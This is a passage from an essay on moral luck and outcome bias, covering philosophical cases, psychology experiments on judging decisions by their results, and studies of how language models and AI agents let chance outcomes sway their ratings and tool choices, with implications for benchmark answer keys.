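Hartman has an argument that doesn't depend on those feelings. Three people each plan a murder and have a single chance to shoot. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman expects us to agree that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although the only difference between them is Sneezy's allergy. If so, luck in circumstances affects blame. Hartman concludes that luck in results should too, because the difference between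 Off-Target and Bulls-Eye is so similar.

Many people will object that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy. Luck in circumstances is more convincing in Nagel's example of a concentration camp officer who would have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. But the officer's case is much less like a bullet hitting a bird, because years of different choices separate him from the harmless man he might have been. Hartman's argument therefore seems weakest in the case that best supports its premise. It is still a problem for anyone who rules out luck in results but accepts every other kind.

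Suppose that the argument succeeds anyway. It would still give a consequence key less support than one might expect. Michael Otsuka accepts that bad results can add to blame, but only for people who could have avoided blame altogether and chose to take the risk. On that view, nobody can blame the mayor who evacuated, whatever the river does. The mayor who stayed put is to blame on a dry night and more to blame on a wet one. Nagel suggests something similar for negligence, where he thinks culpability corresponds to the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. (This can't be literally true. It would clear a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, and Nagel himself says that driver is guilty of something.)

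These views let the result settle how much blame a careless person deserves, but they don't turn carelessness into good conduct. Marking the second mayor's choice "right" in an answer key because the night was dry would require Nagel's much bolder claim about revolutionaries, that success can reverse the judgment.

### Owing more without deserving more blame

Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse about it than a passenger beside him, and we would think something was wrong with him if he got over it too easily. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. It often comes with a wish to make amends. To test whether someone has it, Williams asks whether they would feel at ease once an insurance company had paid the victim.

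Nobody blames this driver, but he seems to owe the family something. Susan Wolf uses this case to help explain harder ones. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice requires, much as a generous person gives more than they have to. On this approach, a reckless driver who kills someone should feel worse and do more than one who doesn't, and we mistake that difference for a difference in blame. *Moral Luck, Control, and the Bases of Desert* also allows that an unlucky driver can be liable for a death, and can owe expressions of comfort and regret, without being blameworthy for it. *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* separates responsibility that expresses a person's faults from responsibility that links a person to an event, and finds that two people can be equally at fault but differ in what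 they are linked to.

Critics reply that this view misdescribes how we judge people. Darren Domsky observes that we want the killer to feel worse and also judge the killer to be more blameworthy. Moore asks why it should be inappropriate for everyone else to blame drivers more after a death if it is appropriate for the drivers to blame themselves more. So the view handles the case of the blameless lorry driver very well, but the case of the reckless pair less well.

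The distinction is still useful to someone writing a test, whichever side is right, because questions about what someone owes need different treatment from questions about fault. If a case asks whether a mayor should apologise, compensate a family or open a shelter, the answer should take the flood into account. It is harder to say which kind of question punishment raises. American law mostly punishes attempts less than completed crimes, but the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, prescribes the same punishment for both for at least some offences. A legal system could also have reasons to punish attempts less that are unrelated to blame, such as deterrence and privacy.

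### Three meanings of "right"

The debate about moral luck is mostly about blame, while the questions in a moral benchmark are more often about whether an act was right or wrong. Those words are ambiguous. An act can be right by the facts, meaning it really was the best option; right by the evidence, meaning it was the best choice given the information available to the agent; or right by the agent's own beliefs, however badly founded.

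Suppose the second mayor misread the forecast of 30% as 3%. The expected harm of staying would have seemed to be 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 units of harm from an evacuation. If the night stayed dry, the mayor's decision was right given the facts, wrong given the evidence, and right given the mayor's own beliefs. If a test question doesn't specify which sense of "right" it means, graders have no grounds for rejecting either answer.

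In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case in which the best choice given the evidence is not the best choice given the facts. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

She should obviously give drug A. Yet she knows for certain that one of the other drugs, B or C, would do better. Suppose relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000. Drug A is then worth 8, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

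Jill's choice never turns out to be the best one, whereas evacuating is the best choice for the mayors on three nights in ten. If a test counts an act as right only when no alternative would have turned out better, Jill will score 0 on 100 patients like hers. A colleague who tosses a coin between B and C will score about 50 and kill about 50 people. Adding more cases doesn't help, because the answer key measures the wrong thing. Adding up the benefits would rank the two doctors correctly, at 800 for Jill and about −49,500 for the colleague, but the test would no longer measure whether each act was the right one.

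### The case for judging by actual results

Some philosophers accept that Jill acts wrongly. According to objective consequentialism, an act is right if and only if its actual consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative.

The best argument for this starts from what people want to know when they make a decision. Jill wants to know which drug will cure her patient, and her evidence matters to her only because it bears on that. If a pharmacist called to say that the cure was B, she would take this as the answer to her question about what to do. She would be appalled if the pharmacist knew about B but advised her to stick with A because it fitted her evidence. Thomson similarly argued that a moral adviser's job includes finding out the facts, beyond what the person asking believes. It also seems natural for Jill to say afterwards that she should have given B, if only she had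 known.

A defender of the evidence-based view can reply that the pharmacist's call changes Jill's evidence, and so changes the right choice from A to B. This fits the advice equally well and avoids the conclusion that a conscientious doctor would knowingly do wrong. Peter Graham, who defends the objective view, accepts that conclusion. He argues that a conscientious person will sometimes choose a certain minor wrong over the risk of a terrible one. His answer is coherent, but it means that an objectivist needs another standard to guide Jill's choice, and in her case that standard weighs risks much as the evidence-based view does.

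Defenders of the objective view have generally said the same. J. J. C. Smart, a leading utilitarian, called an act "right" if it actually had the best results, and "rational" if it was likely to have the best results on the evidence available to the agent. His example is someone who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 to save a drowning man, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart thinks the rescuer did the wrong thing but perhaps deserves a medal, because the desire to save lives usually leads people to act rightly and is worth encouraging. In 1984, Peter Railton similarly distinguished a standard for judging which acts are right from a method for making decisions. He argued that someone who accepts the consequentialist standard may do better by not always calculating consequences.

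A consequence key could therefore accurately record which acts were right in Smart's sense (leaving aside that nobody ever learns all the consequences of an act). It would still be a poor test of a model's judgment, because saying to save the drowning stranger is the answer Smart would want from the model but would be wrong according to the key.

### When ignorance is itself the fault

Judging people by what they knew at the time can let them off too lightly. Imagine a third mayor who never opens the envelope containing the forecast. This mayor knows only that the river floods on one night in a hundred, so the expected harm of staying is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Staying is the better choice on that information, but the mayor should have opened the envelope.

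In W. K. Clifford's classic example from 1877, a shipowner doubts that an old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts without having it inspected, and sincerely believes it is safe when it sails full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence before him. Clifford then asks whether the owner would have been less guilty if the ship had arrived safely, and answers, "Not one jot." He judges the owner by whether the evidence justified his belief, so neither sincerity nor a safe voyage would excuse him.

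Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, makes this a general requirement. Caring about other people's welfare isn't enough to meet one's obligations. Meeting them also requires assessing circumstances and probabilities, which is often difficult, and allowing for one's own capacity for error. One example of failing to do this is a civilised politician who appeases an insatiable aggressor out of wishful thinking.

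How much someone ought to find out depends on what the information is worth. Suppose the mayors could telephone a gauge keeper upstream who knows for certain whether the river will flood. Without the call, their best option is to evacuate, for a loss of 2 units. With it, they would evacuate only on the 30% of nights when a flood is coming, for an average loss of 0.30 × 2 = 0.6. The call is therefore worth 1.4 units, and a mayor who can make it for less should do so. So even the mayor who evacuated may have been wrong not to call first, and would still have been wrong if a flood then hit the empty town. But nobody could reasonably expect a mayor to commission a riverbed survey that would finish too late to inform the decision.

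All of this is still an ex ante judgment, since the mayors could estimate the value of the call before making it. The better standard is what the agent could reasonably have found out, given the time and effort required. But this standard is vulnerable to hindsight bias, since a grader who knows about the disaster is tempted to say that the agent should have known. Kneer and Machery note that law and most ethical theories define negligence by the probability of harm at the time of action, so an accident may be some evidence that the risk was high, but it doesn't make the agent more negligent. A test can limit the problem by stating in each case what the agent could have checked and how much effort that would have taken.

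Holly Smith (1983) discusses a doctor who hasn't kept up with the medical journals and gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. The latest issue would have warned him. Another doctor might skip the same issue and never treat a premature baby. Both failed to read it, and whether the first doctor is more blameworthy is the same problem of resultant luck as in the case of the two drivers.

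### What a result may count toward

The answer depends on what the test is grading, which the question put to the model ought to make clear.

| What the test grades | Example | May the result count? |
|---|---|---|
| **Act**, by the facts | Did staying put turn out to be the best option? | Yes, together with what the alternatives would have led to. |
| **Decision**, by the evidence | Was staying put a sound choice on that forecast? | No, if the grader knows the information, options and stakes, including what the mayor could have checked. Otherwise only as a clue to these. |
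| **Blame** | How much blame does the mayor deserve? | Disputed. Moore, Hartman and Otsuka say it can add to the blame of someone already at fault. Zimmerman and Richards say it can't. |
| **What the agent owes** | Should the mayor compensate the families? | Yes, even if the mayor did nothing wrong. |
| **Character** | Is the mayor reckless? | Only as evidence, and one result is usually weak evidence. |

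## Experiments on how people judge decisions after the fact

The result of a decision should not affect a rating of its quality once the rater knows what the decider knew. To test whether people can ignore the result, psychologists usually give them vignettes, short written cases that differ only in the ending, and compare the ratings.

### A heart operation with two endings

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop work he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

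The risk of death is 8% in both versions. On a simple reading, the man would live 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average with the operation and 10 without it. People could disagree about whether the extra years and the pain relief are worth an 8% chance of dying at once, and the researchers chose that figure to make the decision look difficult. But the answer doesn't depend on whether this man dies.

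The students used a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate the thinking that went into the decision. They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap between good and bad outcomes was 0.70. Students rated the version with the good outcome higher in 44% of the comparisons, the version with the bad outcome higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest.

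The design may have hidden some of the effect because each student rated both versions. The researchers placed the two versions far apart in the list, but many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated decisions significantly higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight also said that outcomes had not influenced them, but their ratings for good and bad outcomes differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points. The sample is small, but it seems that someone can rightly believe outcomes shouldn't count and still be influenced by them without noticing.

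### Ruling out other explanations

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something the vignette left out, which would make the death reasonable evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, with 40 students, on gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

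The students' ratings also depended on the result of the option the man turned down. When he took the sure $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People who judge the mayors this way would rate the one who evacuated lower after learning that the river had stayed low.

Students may also have taken "bad decision" to mean a decision that turned out badly, as people often do in conversation. In an experiment with 29 students, Baron and Hershey asked them not only to rate the decision but also to predict the physician's future competence, supposedly to help prospective patients. They told the students that the physician had no further information and did not perform the surgery. They also analysed each kind of rating only for students who said that the outcome should not affect it. The gap was still significant, but only 2.9 points on the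 60-point scale for decisions and 3.4 points on the 0-to-100 scale for competence. As a share of the scale, the gap for decisions was less than half that in the first experiment, so the wording may account for some of the original effect.

One student who wanted outcomes to count wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions", which treats luck as a skill. Baron and Hershey also suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so that a death makes the risk of death seem a stronger objection. They found signs of this when physicians decided on surgery but not when patients did, so it can be only part of the explanation.

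Their last experiment set the outcome against the quality of the decision. Each of 111 students from Baron's class on thinking and decision making imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each $20. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. In the versions that began with the mystery deck, the other student always switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red card, which was a reason to stay with the mystery deck.

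About half the participants in these versions did not change their minds about letting the other student choose for them again. Of those who did, 13 out of 14 became more willing after the worse decider won twice by luck, and 12 out of 15 became less willing after two losses.

### When each person sees one ending

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 online participants. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and showed each participant only one ending. Participants had to answer questions about the risk and the result correctly before they could continue, so the researchers could be fairly sure nobody had overlooked the 8% risk.

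Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. In another version the patient made the decision himself, and the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. The same comparisons in 1988 gave 0.53 and 0.21, but those participants rated both endings, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable.

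Aiyer and colleagues' participants disagreed with the 1988 students about whether the outcome should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), every group averaged above 4. Even the people who answered 1 or 2 rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success than after a failure (*d* = 0.64), but there were only 44 of them, so the true *d* could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

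One reason for the disagreement may be that the students had just rated matched pairs, which makes it obvious that only luck differs. The online participants had just rated a single case, so some may have been defending their answer. Others may have reasonably thought that a patient's death is often a clue to how careful the doctor was. Either way, a test writer can't assume that raters share the researchers' idea of what they are rating.

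Neither experiment included a version with no ending, so they can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues added such a version to a study of parents so they could measure shifts in either direction.

The largest sample comes from the *Twin-2K-500* survey, whose respondents rated the physician's decision 0.78 points higher after a success than after a death. When the same people rated the same versions about four weeks later, the gap narrowed to 0.60, with ratings of 1.64 after a success and 1.04 after a death.

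Those figures don't measure outcome bias cleanly, because the fatal operation in the survey had a lower risk (2%) than the successful one (8%). By the same simple arithmetic, the fatal operation offered an average of 14.7 more years, compared with 13.8 for the successful one. Anyone rating only the decision should therefore have preferred the fatal operation. If respondents gave any credit for the lower risk, the survey understates how much the outcome affected them.

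### Misremembering the odds

The operation vignette gives the risk as a number, and the odds on a fair roulette wheel are known. In most real cases, raters have to estimate the odds themselves, and hindsight bias can affect their estimates.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975, in a study that Baron and Hershey summarise. People read a scenario, learned how it ended, and then estimated how probable that ending would seem to readers who did not know it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such readers actually gave. Knowing the ending also changed which details people considered relevant.

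In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case, knowledge of a flood more than doubled the share of participants who thought the city should have paid for a precaution, which shows how hindsight can affect a finding of fault. They also gave a third group the same case with a warning about hindsight, but the warning made no significant difference. People who are warned learn that their estimate is probably too high, but to correct it they would need to know what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, and they can no longer easily recover that.

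### Wrongness, blame and punishment

A moral benchmark is more likely to test judgments of whether an act was wrong than of whether it was a good decision. The psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that the effect of an outcome depends on which moral question people are asked. In one vignette, Jenny takes a sculpture class and either does or does not burn her partner's hand while welding. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, report that when Jenny meant no harm, participants assigned her substantially more blame and punishment if she burned the hand, but did not judge her act more wrong.

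Cushman proposed that judgments of wrongness depend on what a person intended and believed, while blame and punishment also depend on the harm the person caused. If he is right, test writers could avoid much of the outcome bias by asking about wrongness rather than blame.

Kneer and Machery divide the judgments differently. One of their vignettes resembles Nagel's example of the baby in the bath. Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. She returns to find that he has drowned. Beth does the same, but returns to find her son still standing there. In another vignette, a toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and doesn't test the paint. Three children die in one version and none die in the other.

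The researchers asked participants how wrong and how permissible the act was, and how much blame and punishment the person deserved. In the bath case, 196 participants saw one ending and 95 saw both. In the toymaker case, 320 participants saw both endings.

| | Bath, one ending each: gap (*d*) | Bath, both endings: gap (*d*) | Bath, both endings: judged both alike | Toymaker, both endings: judged both alike |
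|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 83% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% | 90% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% | 55% |

Seeing both endings reduced every gap, and the remaining gaps came from a minority of participants. In these results, judgments of blame followed the same pattern as judgments of wrongness, and only judgments of punishment differed, contrary to Cushman's account. When Kneer and Machery asked another group to compare the two mothers directly, 87% agreed that they were equally blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment.

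People who saw both endings may have given their considered views, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about and given matching answers to look consistent. The punishment ratings count against the second explanation, because many of the same participants gave the lucky and unlucky mothers different punishments. Kneer and Machery also asked 121 people about the principle without showing them any cases. About three quarters said that two people who differ only in luck are equally wrong and equally blameworthy, and just over half said the same of punishment.

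### Does the ending act through perceived carelessness?

Kneer and Machery gave the bath vignette to 566 more participants to find out why the ending affects people's judgments when they see only one ending. Those who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have known an accident was likely, but they did not think she had known more about the danger.

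The ending therefore seems to change people's estimate of the risk, which affects how negligent they think the mother was and, in turn, their verdict. In the toymaker case, once the researchers accounted statistically for this indirect effect, they found no significant direct effect of the ending on judgments of wrongness or blame, but they still found one on punishment.

This is hard to reconcile with the heart operation case, where participants knew the risk and still showed a large gap. Perhaps people judge correctness by which option turned out best, and wrongness by how the person behaved. Or perhaps participants did not fully believe the 8% in the operation case, and took the death as a sign that this patient had been in more danger than most. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that their participants may have doubted what they read about what the decider knew. Asking participants about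 both correctness and wrongness in a case with stated odds would help to settle this.

Nobes and colleagues also think that perceived negligence explains most of the effect on blame. They used a vignette about Peter Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom, taking him for an intruder. The man turns out to be a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had a key. In an earlier version of the story by Alicke and Davis (1989), average blame rose from 3.61 to 5.78 on a ten-point scale when the victim was an innocent friend.

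Later researchers varied Garmess's weapon, because people consider it more negligent to keep and use a gun than a baseball bat. Enzle and Hawkins (1992) found that the victim's identity affected blame only if Garmess used a gun. Mazzocco and others (2004) found that it affected blame with either weapon. Nobes and colleagues, with 300 participants, found a clear effect with the bat but no significant effect on blame with the gun. Because the results differ even with the same story, it is unclear how carelessness and bad luck combine in people's judgments.

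Perceived negligence influenced judgments more consistently. Participants rated Garmess as more negligent when he had killed the boyfriend, and these ratings had a substantial effect on judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment. In a second experiment, with 241 participants, Nobes and colleagues sharpened the contrasts by varying whether the man was armed and whether the suspected intruder was harmed. Perceived negligence again affected all three judgments, but the outcome now also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

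That direct effect can be very large. In a 2022 study by Nobes and Martin, participants judged a driver who steered through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid some sticks, 3% gave her a jail sentence, compared with 80% who wanted her jailed for several months or more when it hid two children.

Nobes and colleagues suggest that people who infer negligence from harm may be reasoning sensibly. The story about Jenny leaves out whether she took any precautions, so the burned hand is some evidence that she did not. This is a fair defence of the people who judged Jenny, but it works less well for those who judged Garmess. He attacked a shadow in both versions, and who it turned out to be is very little evidence of how careful he was.

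Blame might come first instead. In Alicke's theory, people react to a bad outcome by blaming someone, then call that person negligent to justify the blame. Participants in these studies rated blame and negligence in the same questionnaire, so statistical analysis of their answers can't establish which judgment caused the other.

The effect on blame is usually modest. Nobes and colleagues cite a review by Robbennolt (2000) that combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between an outcome's severity and how much people blamed someone for it. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, close to Kneer and Machery's figure for the bath. The effect on ratings of the physician's decision was about three times as large.

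### Asking a language model first

A warning did not help the participants who judged the flood case, but specific advice might. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the research organisation the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), describes an online experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. (An LLM is a large language model.) Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport. A very accurate app showed that 15% of drivers arrive late by the motorway and 11% by a route through an industrial area. They took the industrial route, and their passenger either caught the flight or missed it. They then chose a route for the next trip.

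The industrial route is still the better choice after a missed flight. Even if the app based its 11% late-arrival rate on only 100 trips, one more late arrival would raise it to just under 12% (12 in 101). Yet among participants without an AI model, the share choosing the motorway was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a caught one. The difference was 10 points among those who had to consult a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, before answering. Making the model optional did not significantly reduce the gap, and neither did having it ask reflective questions instead of giving answers.

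The improvement is less certain because 94% of attentive participants finished the survey without a model, but only 70% finished when they had to consult one. If the people most easily swayed by a missed flight were also the ones who quit, their absence would make the model seem more helpful than it was. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, uneven dropout could greatly weaken or even reverse some of its results, including this one.

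Participants could also copy the model's recommendation. BIT did not retest outcome bias without the model, but it did retest the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. The model had reduced that bias too, but the benefit did not carry over when participants faced a new case without it. In the taxi question, participants also chose what to do next rather than rating the last decision, so their answers are only indirect evidence of how people would grade someone else.

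### Labels from people who know the ending

Vignette experiments provide good evidence that an ending changes judgments, because the researchers hold everything else fixed and assign the endings at random. They provide weaker evidence of how large the change would be in other settings, because participants read a paragraph about a stranger and have nothing at stake, and most of the people in these studies were American or British. Nobes and colleagues mention research in which the Yasawan people of Fiji judged accidental harms more severely than failed attempts to cause harm.

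Some evidence comes from outside such questionnaires. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it revealed almost nothing. They also cite work suggesting that senior people show less outcome bias in medical settings, so expertise may reduce the problem. It doesn't remove it, though, since anesthesiologists reviewing other doctors' care show a similar effect.

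People who write answer keys for AI tests, or rate answers to train a model, are in much the same position as these participants if they know how a case ended. Suppose each rater sees one account of a decision, including its result, and ratings follow a bell curve. A *d* of 1.10 then means that a random rater of the lucky version will give a higher score than a random rater of the unlucky version about 78% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. For blame, a *d* of 0.35 means that the unlucky person gets the harsher rating about 60% of the time.

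Hiring more raters would not correct this bias. With enough raters, a company could establish precisely that people rate the physician at 0.45 after a death, but that rating would still depend on the death. Training on such ratings would reward a model for taking outcomes into account.

Preference labels, for which a rater picks the better of two answers, may not be protected from outcome bias just because the rater sees both. Kneer and Machery's participants saw the same conduct with two endings, so it was clear that only luck differed. A rater who compares two different plans, one of which happened to work, can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference in outcome was luck.

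Whether outcome bias changes a yes-or-no answer key depends on how close the case is. In the 1988 study, the average rating of the physician's decision was on the "correct" side of the scale when the patient lived and just below zero when the patient died. In the 2023 study, the average was on the "correct" side for both endings, so an answer key based on it would have been the same.

A test writer could therefore get some protection from outcome bias by keeping only the cases on which raters agree, as ETHICS did. But if the raters know the endings, this filter can introduce its own bias. In Aiyer and colleagues' data, ratings of the physician spread almost twice as widely after a failure as after a success, with standard deviations of 1.55 and 0.84. Discarding cases with low agreement would tend to remove good decisions that ended badly, which were already scarce in *Moral Stories*.

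## Experiments on how AI models judge decisions after the fact

People who know how a case ended let the ending affect their ratings, so a company might have an AI model write or check its answer key instead. That would help only if knowing the ending affects the model's ratings less than it affects people's.

### Four models from 2023

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, ran eight psychology experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini Pro. Two came from Kneer and Skoczeń's work on legal responsibility, in which a story about a risky act has either a neutral or a bad ending.

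In one experiment, each model first estimated how likely a bad outcome was. It then read one of two endings and rated the probability of harm, recklessness, negligence, blame, punishment, and how much reason the person had to expect no harm. When people did this, the largest difference between the two endings was *d* = 0.83. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed significant differences on all six ratings, and the significant effects across the four models tested ranged from *d* = 1.43 to 5.97.

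Part of the contrast arises because *d* is larger when answers vary less, and the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's (a spread of 0.88 against 1.62). With the same spread as people's answers, the models' effects would have been roughly 0.8 to 3.2. Most would still have been larger than any effect in people, but by a much smaller margin.

Many of the answers were also unusable. Out of 100 attempts each, GPT-4 gave 99 valid responses, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28. Llama 2's two groups of answers already differed before the model had seen any ending (*d* = 0.60). GPT-4's results are therefore the most reliable.

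In the other experiment, the models saw both endings before answering. GPT-4 put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid responses, and its ratings of recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between endings. But it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. Moore or Hartman could defend these answers, since they think a bad result can add to the blame of someone already at fault. GPT-4's answers when it saw only one ending are much harder to defend, because it rated the same conduct as more negligent when the ending was bad.

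Showing both endings reduces outcome bias in people, but it didn't reliably do so in the other models and sometimes increased it. The outcome's effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but the effect on its blame ratings rose from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2, the effect grew on every question except the one about the person's reasons.

### Lessons written after good and bad luck

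Developers have long since replaced all four of those models. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models in use in October 2026, in a setting where judging decisions by luck could do practical harm. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against repeating it.

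The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting the night's sales records. Each task had two tools that cost the same, and a log showed how often each had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had picked one of the tools and either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. This gives the same four combinations of choice and outcome as the mayors' table, except that here the researcher set the outcome.

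A model read an account of the run and wrote a lesson from it, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents that has one prompt for successes and another for failures. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Other sessions replaced the lesson with an irrelevant fact or with the lesson the model had written after reading the opposite ending.

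The correct choice was easy to work out, and Nakayashiki designed every task so that no single further result could change which tool was better. In a sample task, the better tool had worked 202 times out of 240 (84.2%) and the other 145 times out of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only to 83.8%.

After the better tool failed by chance, models given the lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% with either the irrelevant fact or the lesson written from a success. In all of these sessions, the models saw the same log and were told that the last run had failed, so the failure had almost no effect unless a model had turned it into a lesson. When the lesson written from the failure followed a reported success, the rate was 0.2%.

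We don't know whether the lesson's advice caused this, because a lesson about a failure also mentions the failure a second time. The study had no version that repeated the fact without drawing a lesson.

Some of the switches may also have been reasonable. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where agents were told in the log that failures were independent one-off events, and about 18 points in the other half, where they weren't told either way. An agent that doesn't know whether failures are independent might suspect that the tool has developed a fault, so only the 4-point effect is clearly a mistake.

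The models differed greatly in how often they chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance, as the table shows. The last two columns show the results of two attempted remedies.

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Standard lesson | Lesson with a note on decision quality | Lesson from one prompt for both endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
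| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

The average across all models is the most reliable result because Nakayashiki specified that test in advance and treated comparisons between models as exploratory. Each model also read only its own lessons, so a high rate could come from writing bad lessons or misusing good ones.

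Two of the published examples suggest how this happens. After one failure, Claude Opus 5.5 called it "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. Qwen 3.8 Max sensibly wrote that an agent whose backup tool fails should try the other tool in the same run. But the next Qwen session applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool, before anything had gone wrong. Nakayashiki did not measure how often models misapplied advice in this way.

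Lucky successes had no detectable effect. After the worse tool happened to work, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. In Baron and Hershey's card experiment, by contrast, most students whose view changed after lucky wins became more willing to trust the worse decider. ReasoningBank's prompts may explain why failures and successes differed in their effects. With the prompt for failures, the model has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent that in future, which presupposes that someone made a mistake. Another possible explanation is that the scripted agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Nakayashiki tested neither explanation.

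The first remedy added three sentences to the prompt asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome. This cut the average rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same prompt after successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. It cut the rate to 3.1%, though we can't tell which of its two changes helped. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

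Both remedies could also have a drawback that the study didn't measure, since none of the failures meant that a tool had broken. A model that ignored every failure would have scored perfectly, but in practice it would keep using a broken tool.

Developers also cannot find the problem just by checking whether a model follows bad instructions. In another part of the study, the memory contained an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 chose that tool in none of 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 in four, yet both were swayed by lessons they had written themselves after bad luck.

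The study tests tool choice, not ethics. Nobody in its tasks is harmed or deserves blame, and the models never rate the earlier decision. A model that picks the right tool after a failure might still condemn a physician whose patient dies.

### Past cases with switched decisions

A developer can also tell a model how earlier cases were decided, so that it decides new ones consistently. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested what happens when those records are wrong. They gave models a written policy, a request for a refund or similar benefit, and three past cases, then switched the past cases' recorded decisions without changing their facts.

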